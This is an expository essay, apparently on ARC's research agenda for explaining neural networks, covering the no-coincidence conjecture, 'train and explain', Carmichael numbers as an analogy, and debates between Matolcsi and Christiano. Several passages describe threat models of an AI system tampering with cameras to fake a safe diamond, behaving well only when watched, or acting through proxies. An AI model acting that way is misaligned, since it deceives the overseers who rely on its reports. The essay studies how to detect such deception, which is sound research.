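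If the second condition said 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the 99% can be raised arbitrarily close to 100%, but V then takes longer to run. If V could become more accurate with very little extra time, we could make its error rate so low that it would have to be right about every circuit, and NP would equal coNP.

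ARC began with a simpler conjecture about circuits that always output 1. In that version, V could handle most circuits by trying a few random inputs, without any advice. In the new version, only about one relevant input in 2ⁿ would reveal that a typical circuit lacks the property, so trying random inputs is infeasible for large n. However, the conjecture doesn't require π to describe the circuit's structure, and ARC accepts that the conjecture might be true for some unsatisfying reason.

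Many theoretical computer scientists expect the conjecture to be false. If it is refuted, ARC could stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction. A proof may be impossible, because it would have to rule out any circuit that has the property purely by chance. ARC thinks this probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, even if no such circuit exists.

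### Train and explain

The conjecture about circuits says that advice exists, but someone still has to find it. *competing with sampling* therefore includes a stronger version of the matching sampling principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T uses a string of random choices s, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data, to produce the weights T(s). The claim is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that uses the same s to produce the advice E(s), with

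Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

With this advice, the estimation algorithm must do at least as well as sampling, on average over the random choices made in training. Because E has s, it can replay the whole training run and examine the network at each step.

If E takes as long as T, explaining the network doubles the total computation. The post calls this a 100% tax and considers it small if it avoids catastrophe. But big-O notation allows any constant factor, so an E that took 1,000 times as long as T would also satisfy the claim. Even if the claim were proved, a company might not be able to afford to run E.

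Watching the training run can reveal things that are hard to find in the finished weights. For example, if T were designed to select an unlucky network, E could detect this and record it in the advice. The estimation algorithm would not need to check that record, because the guarantee covers the advice E produces in typical training runs.

ARC's unfinished method for networks with one very wide hidden layer is the closest to a working case. The advice in this method is a set of coefficients, which ARC believes E can learn in parallel with training.

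For networks in general, the post suggests compressing the weights into a shorter program that quickly rebuilds them, and using that program as the advice. The estimation algorithm would then only have to handle programs that nobody can shorten further. If training has enough time to find weights with some special structure, E would need to find the matching compression in about the same time, and the post says it's unclear whether E could.

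### Primes and impostors

An explanation of the vault network has to distinguish a safe diamond from a faked picture. ARC connects this to the more basic question of whether we can always find an efficient test to distinguish two different mechanisms that lead to the same output. If we can't, even perfect labels would not help us train a reporter to determine whether the diamond is safe, because there would be no feasible rule for it to learn.

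The best worked example comes from testing whether a number is prime. If n is prime and a is a smaller positive whole number, dividing aⁿ by n always leaves a remainder of a. For n = 7 and a = 2, 2⁷ = 128 = 18 × 7 + 2, so the remainder is 2. For n = 9 and a = 2, 2⁹ = 512 = 56 × 9 + 8, so the remainder is 8 instead of 2, and 9 is not prime. The Fermat test does this calculation for a random a, and a computer can do it quickly even when n has hundreds of digits.

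A few other numbers also pass. For example, 341 = 11 × 31 passes with a = 2 but fails with some other values of a. However, Gordon College's *Primes — Probably*, part of an online number theory text, reports that 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every prime a, which means it passes for every other a as well. Mathematicians call such numbers Carmichael numbers.

The number 561 passes because of its prime factors, 3, 11 and 17. If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For these three primes, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So if a shares no factor with 561, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by each of the three primes, and therefore when divided by 561. Multiplying by a gives a⁵⁶¹, which leaves the same remainder as a.

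A prime n passes because its only prime factor p is n itself, so p − 1 equals n − 1. A Carmichael number has several prime factors, and it passes because p − 1 happens to divide n − 1 for each of them. It needs at least three, as Stanford's *Carmichael Numbers* shows. If n = pq and p is the larger factor, then n − 1 = q(p − 1) + (q − 1), so p − 1 would have to divide q − 1, which is impossible because q − 1 is smaller.

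Suppose we ask an AI system for a large prime with some extra property and check its answers with the Fermat test. If the property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, a long search may well end with a Carmichael number. Similarly, a system that searches for actions after which the camera shows a diamond may end up tampering with the camera, and its predictions may contain nothing that distinguishes this from a case where the diamond is really there.

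For primes, there is a better test, known as Miller–Rabin. When n is prime, only 1 and n − 1 leave a remainder of 1 when we square them and divide by n. So we take the Fermat calculation and keep halving the exponent:

1. 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when we divide it by 561, as it would for a prime.
2. 2²⁸⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1.
3. 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67.

But 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. So 67 is another number whose square leaves a remainder of 1, and 561 can't be prime. With a few random choices of a, this test will very probably expose any number that isn't prime. It's important that the choices are random. *Ours goes to 211* (Alcantarilla Sánchez, Cottaar and colleagues, 2026) reports Carmichael numbers that pass another strong test, Solovay–Strassen, for 47 different prime values of a.

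Christiano has said that every case he knows of with two clearly distinct mechanisms also has an efficient way to tell them apart. The history of primality testing is less reassuring. The Fermat test fails on Carmichael numbers, and mathematicians had it long before they found efficient tests without this flaw in the 1970s. The better tests are also more complicated, so training might produce only the Fermat test.

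Christiano would like an automatic way to turn the Fermat test, an explanation of why it works, and a little advice into a test that excludes Carmichael numbers. Without using any facts about numbers, the method would have to discover something that took number theorists a very long time to find, which he calls a tall order. He guessed a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors.

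One reader replied that a system that confuses Carmichael numbers with primes is incapable rather than dishonest, and that better training data would fix it. Christiano answered that the system can be dangerous without knowing the difference, because it can keep generating actions until one passes the test. Better data would help if we had labelled examples of successful tampering, but if a thief fools every sensor, the people labelling the data will be fooled too.

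The analogy may exaggerate the danger. Being prime is a property with little internal structure to detect. Faking a video takes many steps, and a network that predicts all of them may have to represent the tampering in a form that a test can detect, though nobody has shown that it must.

### Barack Obama and the falling apple

Matolcsi's main objections, from 2025, concern what an explanation may take for granted. Christiano answered them in 2026, after returning to ARC as executive director. By then, ARC planned to explain everything about the computation and take only facts about the data as given.

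If we give GPT-2 the word "Barack", it continues with "Obama". We could explain why from world history, but not from anything inside GPT-2. Matolcsi calls this an empirical regularity, something the network picked up from its training text. Any explanation has to take some of these regularities as given. But if we also take it as given that the model behaves well whenever we ask it to, we will never detect a model that behaves well only because someone is watching. Matolcsi could not see how to decide which regularities an explanation may take as given.

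Christiano draws the line between the computation and the data. An explanation must derive the fact that a chess network is much less likely to win after losing its queen, because this follows from the rules of chess and the two players' programs. It can take what people write after "Barack" from samples of text, because that is a fact about the world. ARC had once expected to accept facts like "a queen is worth nine pawns" without explanation. Christiano agrees that this was alarming, because ARC might have accepted "the model tells the truth" in the same way.

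For a network that plays chess against another program, this settles the objection, since the explanation can't take anything about either program for granted. It is harder to apply to a language model, where someone must decide which facts are about the data. Christiano's rule is to prefer simple facts. A tiny share of a network's parameters can store the link between "Barack" and "Obama", while "this network always behaves well" is about as complicated as the network itself, so the rule excludes that worst case. But the rule is another preference for short descriptions, and ARC still has to work out how to trade simplicity against accuracy. Christiano thinks ARC could test the idea quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't yet do.

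The next difficulty is deciding how the search should use its limited compute. A network might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning a theory that connects them. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better by most standards. But if the search is rewarded for finding such connections, it might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reaches the part of the network that would reveal deception. Matolcsi concluded that the search should explain only as much as the network itself has learned, but never understood how to make that precise.

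In Christiano's newer plan, E would build a single explanation during training that should help with any typical question about the network, so the search no longer has to choose which behaviours to explain. For a network with a trillion parameters, the explanation would also have about a trillion parameters. A very specific question may need extra advice, up to as many bits as it takes to state the question. Picking one question out of a million takes about 20 bits, for example, so it could need about 20 more bits of advice. The explanation leaves out details that have no structure behind them, and the estimation algorithm handles those by using more computing time.

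Christiano accepts that ARC still has to choose which facts about the world to include. He proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the network's loss (its error on the training task), since the network also learned its facts by reducing that loss. This would help with the falling apple, because the search would not have to find Newton's theory if two separate facts predicted the loss just as well.

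But the plan avoids choosing only if E finds all of the network's structure, on the same budget as before. The reply therefore assumes that E can do this in time, which is the claim at issue in "train and explain", so it only moves the problem. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the plan look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps.

Finding most of the structure might not be enough either. Training improves a network's performance, which may be equally good whether the network behaves well sincerely or as a strategy. A search that stops early, after explaining what mattered most for performance, could easily miss why the network behaves well.

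Matolcsi also worries about explanations that appeal to goals. The only short explanation we can give for expecting to find food in a shop is that the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. But someone could explain the vault the same way, by saying that the AI system's goal is for the cameras to show a diamond and that it is good at achieving its goals. That is true whether the system guards the diamond or fakes the picture.

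Christiano's rule excludes this explanation, because the vault's AI system is a computation and we would have to derive its behaviour from its weights. Explanations could still include learned facts about things outside the network, such as "typing a sum into the calculator gives the right answer". The rule therefore doesn't cover cases where the system hires people or builds a second AI system to do the work. Christiano agrees that we would then be unsure whether the new AI system was trustworthy, and adds that the first one would be unsure too. ARC doesn't promise that an aligned system will succeed in aligning the systems it builds. So Matolcsi's objection still holds for tampering by proxy, which may be one of the easiest kinds.

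### Obfuscated weights

Matolcsi also asked what would happen if ARC finished its tools and took them to a company that no longer trained models from scratch and only adjusted one trained years before. E would have missed most of that model's training. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC thought this could make the plan fail, and the company might have to train a new model.

The reason comes from cryptography, where indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If someone padded the two sorting programs from earlier to the same length and obfuscated one, nobody could feasibly work out from the scrambled code which sorting method it came from.

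According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that such obfuscation is possible for any algorithm, including one inside a neural network. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore doing this by making many small random changes to a reversible circuit, each of which preserves its function. ARC's conjecture about coincidences is also about reversible circuits.

An obfuscated program can still have an explanation. The advice could consist of the original program, an explanation of it, and the random choices used to scramble the program. A verifier could then repeat the scrambling and check that it produces the same code. Finding this advice from the scrambled code alone could take impractically long, but someone who watched the scrambling would already have it.

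This is why ARC wants to monitor training and update the advice whenever the network learns something new. If a network's plan relied on a scientific fact that no human knew, the advice would contain that fact too, and the estimated risk of catastrophe could reflect it. ARC believes that, in the worst case, nobody could extract all these facts from a finished model.

Nobody has shown that ordinary training obfuscates anything, so the finished weights may be enough to explain most networks. Even with access to training, E might not find an explanation. Someone who obfuscates a program starts with a readable original, but a network starts with random weights and changes in a huge number of tiny steps, none of them labelled with what the network has just learned. E would have to recognise new structure as it appears, and ARC has no general method for that.

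### The odds

Christiano divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and he gives this less than even odds. In support of the second bet, he points out that mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. If gradient descent can find much more complicated behaviours, perhaps it can find their explanations too.

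That record is better evidence for the first bet than for the second. It shows that explanations are usually found eventually, but "train and explain" requires finding them within a fixed multiple of the time it took to find the phenomenon. Mathematicians can wait decades for an explanation, and in 2025 they still had none for the Hadamard conjecture, but a company training a network can't wait that long.

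Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers. Matolcsi recalls that people at ARC usually said 10–20%, but he puts it at roughly zero. If the plan doesn't work, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
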